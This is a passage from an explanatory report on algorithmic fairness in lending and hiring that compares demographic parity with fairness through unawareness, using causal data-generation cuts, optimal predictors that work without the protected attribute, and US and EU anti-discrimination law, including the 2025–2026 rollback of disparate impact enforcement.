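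Golob and colleagues define the parity cut as removing every directed path from A to Y, meaning every path whose arrows all point towards Y. But a feature can depend on A without such a path. Suppose that parents' origin determines both a person's group and where they live, so the graph contains A ← origin → location → Y. The cut removes nothing because no directed path leads from A to Y, and location remains as good a proxy for the group as before. The north rule would still have a gap of 0.6 among real applicants. Race and age may be related in this way in the COMPAS data, since neither causes the other.

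The definition also leaves out features that Y influences, such as the credit rating in the earlier example. No directed path from A to Y passes through the rating, yet an accurate predictor will use it. For the same reason, this study's unawareness cut, which removes only the direct link between A and Y, does not always achieve unawareness.

The graphs in marginals-based generators have no arrows, so the researchers forbid every path between A and Y that the chosen definition rules out. As the generator chooses which pairs of columns to count, they exclude any pair that would complete a forbidden path. For example, if the generator has already linked location to Y, it will leave out the link between A and location. In the synthetic table, location is then independent of the group but still predicts the label, so a lender will learn the north rule from this table, as from the table with the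 shuffled column.

To protect real people, the owner has to cut the link next to Y, as the rules of van Breugel and colleagues require. A cut elsewhere on the path can make the synthetic table fair without making the model fair. This may be why marginals-based generators left a gap of 0.103 on the Adult dataset, several times the gaps left by the other two kinds of generator. Their higher AUC also fits this explanation, because the model could still use some of the proxies.

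### Comparison with other fairness methods

Golob and colleagues also tested their cuts on Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark of eight fairness methods. They used one marginals-based generator, MST, and a model made of many decision trees. The table shows the parity gaps on real people at a privacy budget of 10.

| Method | Gap, Adult | Gap, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.073 | 0.190 |
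| Reweighing | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Feature repair (Disparate Impact Remover) | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Learned fair representation | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Training under a fairness constraint (exponentiated gradient) | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| Training under a fairness constraint (grid search) | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Adjusting uncertain decisions | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Adjusting decisions for equalized odds | 0.015 | 0.023 |
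| Adjusting decisions for calibration and equalized odds | 0.040 | 0.415 |
| Unawareness cut | 0.062 | 0.155 |
| Conditional parity cut | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Parity cut | 0.006 | 0.148 |

The parity cut had the smallest gap on the Adult dataset, but five of the eight other methods had smaller gaps on COMPAS. At the stricter privacy budget of 1, adjusting decisions for equalized odds also had a smaller gap than the parity cut on the Adult dataset, 0.009 compared with 0.010.

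These figures are little help in judging which method is best in practice, because none of the resulting models was very useful. The researchers report that no method was more than a percentage point more accurate than always predicting the more common label. On the Adult dataset, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 76% of the time and has a parity gap of zero.

Golob and colleagues' main argument is practical. Users can skip or undo a fairness method applied after publication, but a causal link removed in the generator is missing from every copy of the table. This matters to a statistical office that publishes data for people it doesn't know. An owner who reweighs the data and publishes a resampled table gets the same advantage, but reweighing does not guarantee parity even for the most accurate predictor.

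### What the guarantee assumes

The proof of van Breugel and colleagues requires a graph that is Markov compatible with the real population, but the graph need not be correct in every detail. An extra arrow leads the owner to cut more than necessary, which reduces accuracy but not fairness. A missing arrow or a hidden common cause is more dangerous, because the owner may then keep a feature that depends on A.

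An arrow's direction can matter too. In the lending graph, suppose the owner wrongly believes that the staff's decisions influence steady jobs, rather than the reverse. The path from A through Y to job then looks open, and the owner cuts a harmless link. If the owner makes the opposite mistake, they keep a feature that reveals the group.

Correlations alone often cannot determine the causal graph. For example, A → location → Y and A ← location ← Y imply the same independences, so data that fit one graph also fit the other. An owner who learns the graph from data also needs a sample large enough to detect weak links, and must assume faithfulness, which rules out real influences that cancel exactly. This assumption can fail in ordinary situations, such as when a company gives one group a bonus that exactly offsets its disadvantage elsewhere, and a test then finds no link.

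For demographic parity, the features still linked to Y have to be jointly independent of A among real people. The owner can check this without trusting the graph by using Feldman and colleagues' certificate, which has the limits described earlier.

The last assumption is that users want to predict Y accurately. The parity cut leaves location and A in the published table, so a lender who wants to favour group 1 can still do so. A user who trains a model to predict a different column has no guarantee either, since the owner cut only the links to Y.

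An owner who cares only about predicting Y with demographic parity can more simply delete A and the columns that depend on it. In the lending example, this leaves only the job column. The most accurate rule is then the same as after the parity cut, and no rule based on the published features can have a parity gap. Publishing the full synthetic table gives a weaker guarantee, but it may be worthwhile if users need the deleted columns for other purposes or if the real records have to stay private.

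## Meeting both definitions at once: a simulated hiring process

The parity cut in synthetic data satisfies both definitions in the lending example, but only by discarding location, the most useful feature. A less wasteful approach is to use A during training to steer a model towards equal approval rates, then let the finished model decide from X alone. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. The finished model satisfies fairness through unawareness and may come close to demographic parity. A small simulation shows how it can approach parity without using A in its decisions.

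### Work experience and hair length

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, about half of them women, and used 70% of them to train models and the rest to test them. Past employers had looked only at work experience. A candidate with 10.2 years had an even chance of getting the job, and the chance rose steeply around that point, from about 5% at 9 years to 88% at 11. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. Hair length had played no part in hiring, but women's hair averaged 17.5 cm and men's 7.8 cm. (As printed, the paper's formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, but its text and figure show the opposite.)

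A model trained only for accuracy relied on experience. Its predictions matched the past decisions for 96% of the test candidates, but it hired women at 26% of the men's rate. The researchers then trained a model with a method by Zafar and co-authors that limits the correlation between sex and the model's score. The women's rate rose to 105% of the men's, and accuracy fell to 74%.

The second model came close to parity by giving higher scores to applicants with longer hair. Gender was not one of its inputs, so it had to raise the scores of everyone who resembled women. With the averages above, men and women have the same average score only if each centimetre of hair counts as much as about seven months of experience. A man with 8 years of experience and 15 cm of hair then outranks a woman with 12 years and 5 cm.

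In the test results, several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, were rejected because their hair was short. Several men with too little experience were hired because their hair was long. Lipton and colleagues accept that no employer would knowingly use hair length in a hiring model. Hair length stands for any feature that is irrelevant to the job but correlated with the group.

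### Group-specific thresholds

An employer who may use A has a better option. Let η(x, a) be the probability that Y = 1 for someone in group a with features x. The accuracy of any rule is

P(Y = 0) + 2 × E[Ŷ × (η(X, A) − ½)]

so each approval adds more to accuracy the higher that person's η. Now fix the share of each group that the employer will hire. The most accurate way to fill those places is to take the people with the highest η in each group, which means setting one threshold per group. This is true for any pair of shares, so the best rule under any limit on the parity gap, or on the ratio of the two rates, has this form. Lipton and colleagues derive the result from earlier work by Corbett-Davies and co-authors on exact parity. A rule that ignores A and hires the same shares can at best tie, and it ties only if it picks the same people. The equal-rates rule in the lending example is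 also of this type, except that it needs lots because many applicants have the same η.

In the hiring simulation, an employer who wanted to hire a third of each sex would require about 7 years of experience from women and 13 from men. According to the simulation's formulas, these decisions would match past hiring decisions about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the model that rewards long hair.

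Separate thresholds also keep the order of candidates within each group, so no woman loses a job to a less experienced woman. An employer with enough vacancies can close the gap by lowering the women's threshold alone, which harms no woman. Separate thresholds also leave the estimates of η unchanged, whereas a model trained towards parity produces scores whose meaning is unclear.

If the other features reveal A completely, the two approaches become equivalent. A flexible model can infer the group from X and apply that group's threshold without receiving A as an input. Such a model formally satisfies fairness through unawareness, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be just as legally suspect as one that uses A openly. They add that developers then have an incentive to collect features that predict only the group, since these reduce the accuracy lost in achieving parity.

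### Tests on admissions and other real data

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59.

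Training towards parity made the model reject 43 test applicants it would otherwise have admitted. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men whose features resembled those of women. The women's admission rate rose from 71.4% to 77.6% of the men's, the most that the method could achieve. With separate thresholds for men and women, the researchers reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

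They also used five public datasets. The protected group was women for the income and credit datasets, and married people for the other three. Each ratio in the table is the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's. The last column shows what separate thresholds achieve at the same accuracy as the model trained towards parity.

| Dataset | Ordinary model: ratio | Accuracy | Trained towards parity, without A: ratio | Accuracy | Separate thresholds: ratio |
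|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 31% | 85% | 29% | 85% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 89% | 102% | 89% | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | 65% | 87% | 69% | 86% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 80% | 84% | 79% | 100% |

On two datasets, Zafar and co-authors' method even moved the ratio away from parity. The method relies on an approximation, so these figures reflect both the disadvantage of not using A and the weaknesses of this particular method. The theorem applies to every method, but it does not determine how large the difference must be.

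### The case for leaving the attribute out

In the simulation, separate thresholds would reject a man with 12 years of experience and accept a woman with 8, solely because of his sex. A model that rewards long hair treats any two people with the same record alike. Some candidates may object more to separate thresholds than to such a model, and a court may also see a difference, as the section on US lending and hiring rules discusses. Lipton and colleagues accept that training a model towards parity in advance resembles designing a fair test, which fits the Supreme Court's ruling in the firefighters' case mentioned earlier. They also concede that favouring a group can itself be discrimination, and give the example of Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education and also face discrimination there.

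Decision makers often have no choice but to decide without A. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, note that regulations or contracts may allow a developer to use A in training but not in decisions. Asking people which group they belong to may not help either. Zhou and Mareček point out that if a bank surveyed a hundred thousand customers, few might reply, and the response rate could differ greatly between groups.

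The reply is therefore strongest as a point about whether the model is allowed to use sex and has access to it. It does not show that the decisions are independent of sex in any deeper sense, because the model still responds to an estimate of sex. One might hope that a better method could avoid this.

### The best predictor without the attribute

Divol and Gaucher show in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) that the best possible method has the same problem. They study predicting a number, such as a salary, for people in two groups. They look for the predictor f with the smallest mean squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], among all those that use only X and satisfy f(X) ⊥ A.

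The answer was already known for predictors that can use A. The method takes the most accurate forecast for each person, finds its rank within the person's group, and replaces it with the average of the two groups' forecasts at that rank, weighted by group size. This is quantile repair applied to the forecast instead of the features, with a weighted average in place of the median. It preserves the order of people within each group. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many other measures of error. The ranks stay the same, and only the common scale that converts ranks into predictions changes.

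Without A, the best predictor depends on two numbers for each person. One is the ordinary forecast, η(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The other is

Δ(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) / P(A = 1) − P(A = 0 | X = x) / P(A = 0)

which is positive if the features x are more common in group 1 and negative if they are more common in group 0. Divol and Gaucher use a rescaled version, which makes no difference here. People with Δ = 0 keep their ordinary forecast. The method matches the others in pairs, one person with a positive Δ and one with a negative Δ, and gives both partners the prediction

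(|Δ₂| × η₁ + |Δ₁| × η₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two partners. The partner whose features say more about the group moves further. For example, suppose the forecasts are $60,000 and $40,000, and the first person's |Δ| is three times the second's. Both then receive $45,000. There is no general formula for who belongs with whom, so a computer has to find the pairs by solving an optimal transport problem.

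The best predictor thus relies on an estimate of A, as the hair-length model did. Divol and Gaucher also prove that if each combination of features occurs in both groups and the ordinary forecasts violate parity, no predictor without A can satisfy parity and keep people in the order of their ordinary forecasts within each group. If a predictor did both, each prediction would correspond to one ordinary forecast in group 1 and one in group 0. These two forecasts would have to be equal, because people with the same features have the same forecast and the same prediction in both groups. The ordinary forecasts would then have the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption. Some highly qualified members of the disadvantaged group may therefore lose out under any method that satisfies parity without using A.

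For yes-or-no decisions, let τ be the lowest chance of success at which the employer would hire someone if there were no fairness requirement. It depends on how costly the two kinds of error are, and τ = ½ maximises accuracy. The best rule under parity is to accept a candidate if

η(x) ≥ τ + κ × Δ(x)

where κ is the number that equalises the groups' acceptance rates. If A is among the features, Δ has only two possible values and the rule becomes one threshold per group, as Lipton and colleagues found. If not, each person's threshold depends on how closely they resemble group 1.

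### Accepted at a strict cut-off, refused at a looser one

Divol and Gaucher call a problem nested if a candidate whom the employer accepts at one value of τ, such as 60%, is always accepted at lower values, such as 30%. They prove that problems are nested when A is available, and construct a case without A that is not nested. The table restates their construction as counts of applicants, with 300 in each group. Applicants in the same row have the same features, so a predictor without A cannot tell them apart.

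| Row | Group 1 | Group 0 | Chance of success | Decision at τ = 60% | Decision at τ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 65% | Accept | Refuse |
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 55% | Refuse | Accept |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 65% | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | 70 | 130 | 5% | Refuse | Refuse |

At the strict cut-off, the employer accepts rows 1 and 3, which contain 100 people from each group, so parity holds without correction. At the looser cut-off, row 2 also qualifies, but accepting all three rows would admit 60 more people from group 1 than from group 0. The employer can remove this surplus by refusing the 100 people in row 1, refusing the 200 in row 2 or accepting the 200 in row 4. Refusing row 1 causes the employer the smallest loss because these applicants' features point most clearly to group 1, even though they have better prospects than the applicants in row 2. The employer then accepts 150 people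 from each group.

This matters to anyone who wants to publish a single fair score and let users choose their own cut-offs. If the score is independent of A, every cut-off satisfies demographic parity. The best fair forecast gives the best decisions at every cut-off when the problem is nested, but Divol and Gaucher prove that otherwise it gives a suboptimal decision rule for at least one cut-off.

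### What it costs not to know the group

Enforcing parity without A can lower accuracy sharply even when the groups hardly differ, as the lending example shows. Suppose 55 of the 100 applicants in group 1 and 45 of the 100 in group 0 live in the north, and repayment still depends only on location. The north rule now has a parity gap of only 0.1. A lender who knows A can close it by refusing five northerners from group 1 and approving five southerners from group 0, which lowers accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. A lender who knows only location has to treat northerners and southerners alike to close the gap, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Location is such a weak proxy for A that using it to close the gap means changing many decisions.

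Hou and Zhang generalize this. They study the most accurate rule whose disparity is at most α, and the rate at which its errors increase as the employer or lender lowers α. Their result is for equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates among people with positive labels. The rate stays below a fixed number however small α is if the rule can use A, but for some populations it grows in proportion to 1/α if the rule cannot. The same rate also multiplies the errors from a limited sample. A very strict limit on disparity can therefore make a rule that cannot use A too inaccurate to be useful, even though the developer knew everyone's group during training.

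Guessing each person's group and then applying the correction for known groups can fail to produce demographic parity. In the original lending example, applying the equal-rates rule to groups guessed from location gives every northerner a 62.5% chance of approval and every southerner a 37.5% chance, which leaves a parity gap of 0.15. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, found the same failure in their experiments.

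They extend Divol and Gaucher's result to partial parity, in which a developer accepts some dependence on A in return for smaller errors. The effect on predictions depends on how that dependence is measured. With the Wasserstein distance, the two predictions in every pair move part of the way towards each other. With total variation, a pair receives identical predictions if merging them adds little enough error and otherwise keeps its ordinary predictions, so the whole correction falls on only some people.

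Their method, FAUST, needs A for training but not when applied to new people. They tested it on the first-year grades of 20,649 US law students and on violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with race as the protected attribute. It matched or outperformed two earlier methods that also work without A. The version based on the Wasserstein distance came close to the results of a method that uses A. Leaving A out therefore made little difference on these data, which suggests that the large differences in Lipton and colleagues' table were partly due to the method they tested.

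*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers people who belong to several protected groups at once. Here too, the best rule shifts each person's threshold by a weighted sum of the probabilities that they belong to each group.

### Where a data transformation uses the attribute

A data owner who repairs features gets the benefits of separate thresholds without giving A to the predictor, but the repair itself requires A for every new candidate. A is still used, only at an earlier step, so the man who fails with 12 years of experience has the same complaint as before.

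Some transformations, such as the group-blind repair described earlier, do not use a new person's group. A model applied to their output is a function of X alone, so Divol and Gaucher's results apply. If the output is independent of A, the model cannot keep people in order within their groups unless the ordinary forecasts already satisfied parity. The same holds for predictors trained after the parity cut in synthetic data. In the lending example with staff scores, the resulting rule approves a southerner with a steady job and refuses a northerner from the same group who has no steady job, although the staff favoured the northerner.

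Reweighing and massaging use A only to prepare the training data, and Lipton and colleagues count such methods among the disparate learning processes. These methods can lead a model to favour candidates with long hair even if the training step doesn't refer to parity. Suppose half the men and half the women with 10.2 years of experience got the job. Reweighing gives extra weight to the women who got the job and to the men who did not, so the weighted hiring rate for this group becomes about 75% for women and 31% for men. If the owner then deletes the column for sex, long hair predicts being hired in the published table. Deleting hair length as well would prevent this, but experience would then be the only feature left. Unless the employer hired everyone or no one, it could then equalise the rates only by passing over some candidates for less experienced ones of the same sex.

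## Which definition the law requires: United States lending and hiring rules

Lenders and employers in the United States must also consider which uses of A are lawful. Federal law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which roughly corresponds to violating fairness through unawareness. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification, which roughly corresponds to a parity gap. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rules.

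### Disparate treatment depends on intent

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, bans lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, whose provisions on credit scoring closely resemble fairness through unawareness. Lenders may not use any protected attribute as a variable in a scoring system except age, which they may use if the system is statistically sound and does not count old age against anyone.

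But a predictor that leaves out A can still involve disparate treatment. Suppose a lender adopts the north rule to turn away group 0. The rule uses only the address, so it satisfies fairness through unawareness, but the lender has discriminated on purpose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addresses such cases in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a revision it published in April. Under the revised commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful if they function as proxies that a lender designed or applied with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic.

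A second lender might adopt the north rule only because it is accurate, which would not be disparate treatment. The two lenders make identical decisions about every applicant, so no test of the predictor can distinguish them. A court would have to look at other evidence, such as internal documents or the alternatives each lender considered.

### Griggs and the business necessity defence

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements did not mention race, but the Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not shown that the requirements were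 related to job performance, and the Court ruled against it without finding any intent to discriminate.

An employer can defend a disparity by showing that the practice behind it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Congress wrote this test into Title VII in 1991. If the employer succeeds, the people suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Until July 2026, Regulation B contained a similar test for lending, called the effects test. Under that test, a practice that disproportionately harmed one group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well.

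The north rule could pass this test despite its parity gap of 0.6. If someone challenged the gap, the lender could reply that location predicts repayment equally well in both groups and that the equal-rates rule is much less accurate. If a court accepted this, the lender could keep using the north rule. But if records of past rent payments predicted repayment as well as location does, worked equally well in both groups, and produced a smaller gap, the lender would have to use those records instead.

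Disparate impact is therefore closer to conditional parity. The explanatory features R are those that a court accepts, after legal argument, as necessary for the business.

Equal rates are not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and only 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because Title VII protects individuals and failing the test had barred them from promotion. A developer who closes the gap in final decisions can therefore face a claim about one stage of the process.

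### The 80 percent guideline

The 80 percent rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention. A smaller difference can still count as disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on data from very few people.

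Software developers have tended to apply the four-fifths rule more rigidly. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, cite research in which vendors of hiring software treated the threshold as a hard constraint. They also note that the online demonstration of the AI Fairness 360 toolkit counts statistical parity as satisfied once a model passes the threshold. But a selection process can pass and still be unlawful, or fail and still be lawful because the employer has a good justification. Feldman and colleagues' certificate, which is based on this threshold, is therefore useful evidence in a legal case but not enough to decide it.

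### Ricci v. DeStefano and corrections based on race

An employer that corrects a disparity by looking at race can itself be engaging in disparate treatment. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which produced the firefighter data that Feldman and colleagues used. New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of the white candidates passed, compared with 32% of the Black and 20% of the Hispanic candidates. Given the number of vacancies, no Black candidate could have been promoted immediately to either rank. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued.

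The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that the city had discarded the results because of the candidates' race, which it could lawfully do only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The pass rates were well below the 80 percent threshold, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

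A developer who measures a ratio below 0.8 and then adjusts the scores by race is in a similar position to the city. The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. This favours methods used while designing a model over those that change individual results afterwards, though the Court was not considering machine learning.

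For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 goes further than *Ricci*. In the 1980s, many public employment offices reported aptitude scores as percentiles within a candidate's own racial group, which is nearly the same as the first step of Feldman and colleagues' repair. The Act banned this practice. It forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Repairing test scores by ranking men and women separately would therefore violate the Act.

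Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the ruling in *Ricci* but wrote separately that the disparate impact provisions of Title VII "place a racial thumb on the scales". He argued that the provisions push employers to make decisions based on race, which the Constitution might not allow Congress to demand. The majority did not decide that constitutional question. Federal agencies now rely on Scalia's argument to justify abandoning disparate impact.

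### The Texas plan: ranking by school instead of race

A transformation can narrow a racial gap without using anyone's race. In 1996 a federal appeals court barred the University of Texas law school from considering race in admissions. The state legislature responded in 1997 with the Top 10 Percent plan, which admits the top tenth of every high school class. A later law allowed the university's Austin campus to use a stricter cut-off.

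Suppose two schools have 100 students each. The first has 90 students from racial group 1 and 10 from racial group 0, and the second has the reverse. Within each school, both groups do equally well. If a single cut-off for both schools admits 18 students from the first and 2 from the second, then on average 16.4% of group 1 and 3.6% of group 0 get in. Admitting the top 10 students from each school instead removes this gap, because the university then admits 10% of each group.

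Now suppose both schools are evenly mixed and 8 of the top 10 students in each belong to group 1. A single cut-off and the plan both admit 16% of group 1 and 4% of group 0. The plan therefore narrows the gap more when the schools are more segregated.

The legislature knew that Texas schools were segregated when it passed the plan. In a 2013 case about the university's admissions, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "only an ostrich" could regard such alternatives as unconscious of race. Courts have so far allowed similar plans. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the admissions policy of a selective public high school in Virginia that reserves places for the best students from each middle school. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

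A lender that ranked applicants within their neighbourhood would be copying the Texas plan, but it might now face more legal risk than a university. The revised commentary to Regulation B covers proxies intended to advantage a group as well as those intended to disadvantage one. If the lender's documents showed that it had chosen the ranking to approve more Black applicants, a regulator could call this disparate treatment.

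### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so the agencies have had to change their own regulations and practices one by one. In August 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many US banks, announced that its examiners would look only for disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

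The largest change for lenders was the CFPB's revision of Regulation B. The bureau proposed it in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final version unchanged on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this the most significant change since the regulation began.

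The legal dispute is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a different law, the Fair Housing Act, covers disparate impact, partly because its ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home to someone because of race refers to results. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and the CFPB argues that this phrase refers only to a lender's reasons.

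Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. They also note that the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to another section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about results. The CFPB replies that this section sits beside provisions that make sense only if disparate impact exists, and that the credit law has no such provisions. It accepts that the congressional reports support the opponents but gives those reports less weight than the law's text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for lending, and the few appeals courts that accepted such claims said little about the law's wording.

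Opponents also told the bureau that disparate impact claims are especially important for AI credit models, because it is hard to prove what anyone intended. The bureau answered that disparate treatment claims still cover deliberate proxies, and that the effects test might burden developers whose models could expand access to credit. This answer does not help an applicant harmed by a proxy that nobody chose on purpose, like the location variable in the retrained lending model. The bureau acknowledges that neutral practices with unequal results will no longer violate the Act, and describes this as Congress's choice.

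The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the same law against many nonbank lenders, followed on 7 August 2026. It announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims in any context. It will still bring disparate treatment cases under the credit law, including those where a neutral policy hides a discriminatory purpose.

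The FTC argues that because almost every policy affects groups differently, the only reliable protection against a lawsuit is to balance outcomes by race. This overstates the problem if the business necessity defence works, since the lender in the example could then keep the north rule. The FTC replies that the defence gives little protection in practice. Even a lender who relies on it has to measure outcomes by race and look for alternatives with smaller disparities, which the CFPB regards as pressure to make decisions with race in mind.

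The FTC also lists the 80 percent rule among "suspect methodologies" and criticises estimating people's race from their surname and address. Lenders often have no other way to measure a racial gap. Meta uses a similar estimation method in the system it built under its 2022 settlement.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the 80 percent rule. Withdrawal would remove the official threshold but not liability for disparate impact, which is part of Title VII itself. The Justice Department went further in an opinion of 9 June 2026, which the FTC cites. It reasoned that the Constitution bars the federal government from coercing employers into decisions motivated by race. Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts.

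### The laws and lawsuits that remain

Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling allowing these claims stays binding even if the housing department withdraws its regulation. A bank that uses the same model for car loans and mortgages could therefore have to justify the model's disparities only for mortgages.

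State laws also continue to apply. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules against discrimination by lenders. In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had since passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

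On 29 October 2026, the civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts over its revision of Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them, describes the effects test as a longstanding ban on practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. This was the second lawsuit against the revision, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If either lawsuit succeeds, lenders may again have to justify unequal approval rates for every kind of credit.

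### Consequences for lenders who change their data

These changes make fairness through unawareness safer for lenders and demographic parity riskier to pursue. The table gives a rough assessment for a lender under the revised Regulation B.

| Data transformation | When the lender uses A | Disparate treatment risk | Disparate impact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting A | Never | Low, unless the lender chose a proxy on purpose | Remains for mortgages and under state law if proxies leave a gap |
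| Reweighting or relabelling | Before training | Unclear, and higher if the stated aim is to favour a group | Lower if the gap narrows, which the method does not guarantee |
| Repairing features by group | For every applicant | High | Low |

A lender that deletes A complies with the ban on using it as a variable. Before July 2026, the lender also had to be ready to justify any disparity that proxies caused. Federal regulators no longer ask for this justification for most loans other than mortgages, so the lender has less reason to look for a model with a smaller disparity. Lenders would be unwise to stop measuring the disparity, because states and private plaintiffs may still ask about it. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race for such checks, but it declined to add that confirmation to the regulation.

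Reweighting is harder to classify. The finished model does not use A, and the lender applies it to everyone in the same way. But the weights depend on A and are meant to raise one group's approval rate. As the hair-length example showed, a model trained towards parity can reward features only because they are common in the favoured group. A regulator might call these features proxies designed to advantage that group. A lender has a better argument if it reweights to correct a known fault in the data, such as a sample that left out many reliable borrowers from group 0, because it is then trying to make the model accurate.

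Feature repair carries the greatest risk, since the value the model receives depends directly on the applicant's group. It is also hard to carry out, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. A lender may collect this information to test itself for discrimination but may not use it to judge creditworthiness. Group-blind repair avoids these problems when a lender scores new applicants, but its designer still has to explain why it erases some features and keeps others.

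Lenders used to have one clear way to take A into account, the special purpose credit programme. Such a programme could offer loans to a disadvantaged group that would otherwise have trouble getting them, and could require applicants to belong to that group. The revised Regulation B bans for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. On 25 August 2026, NCUA (2026), the federal regulator of credit unions, announced that it and six other agencies had withdrawn a 2022 statement that encouraged such programmes.

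### The European Union's permission to use sensitive data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach to the use of A in preparing data. European data protection law normally restricts processing sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants.

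The conditions suit some data transformations better than others. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep the sensitive data secure, not pass them to other parties, and delete them after correcting the bias. A bank could use ethnicity to compute weights and then delete the column. It would struggle to repair features under these conditions, because repair requires every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use. The permission also would not allow a data owner to send the column to downstream users. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so developers can process them under the ordinary rules.

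In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Article 10(5) concerns access to data and does not require demographic parity. European equality law separately prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Both allow an organisation to justify a disparity.

### Objections to demographic parity

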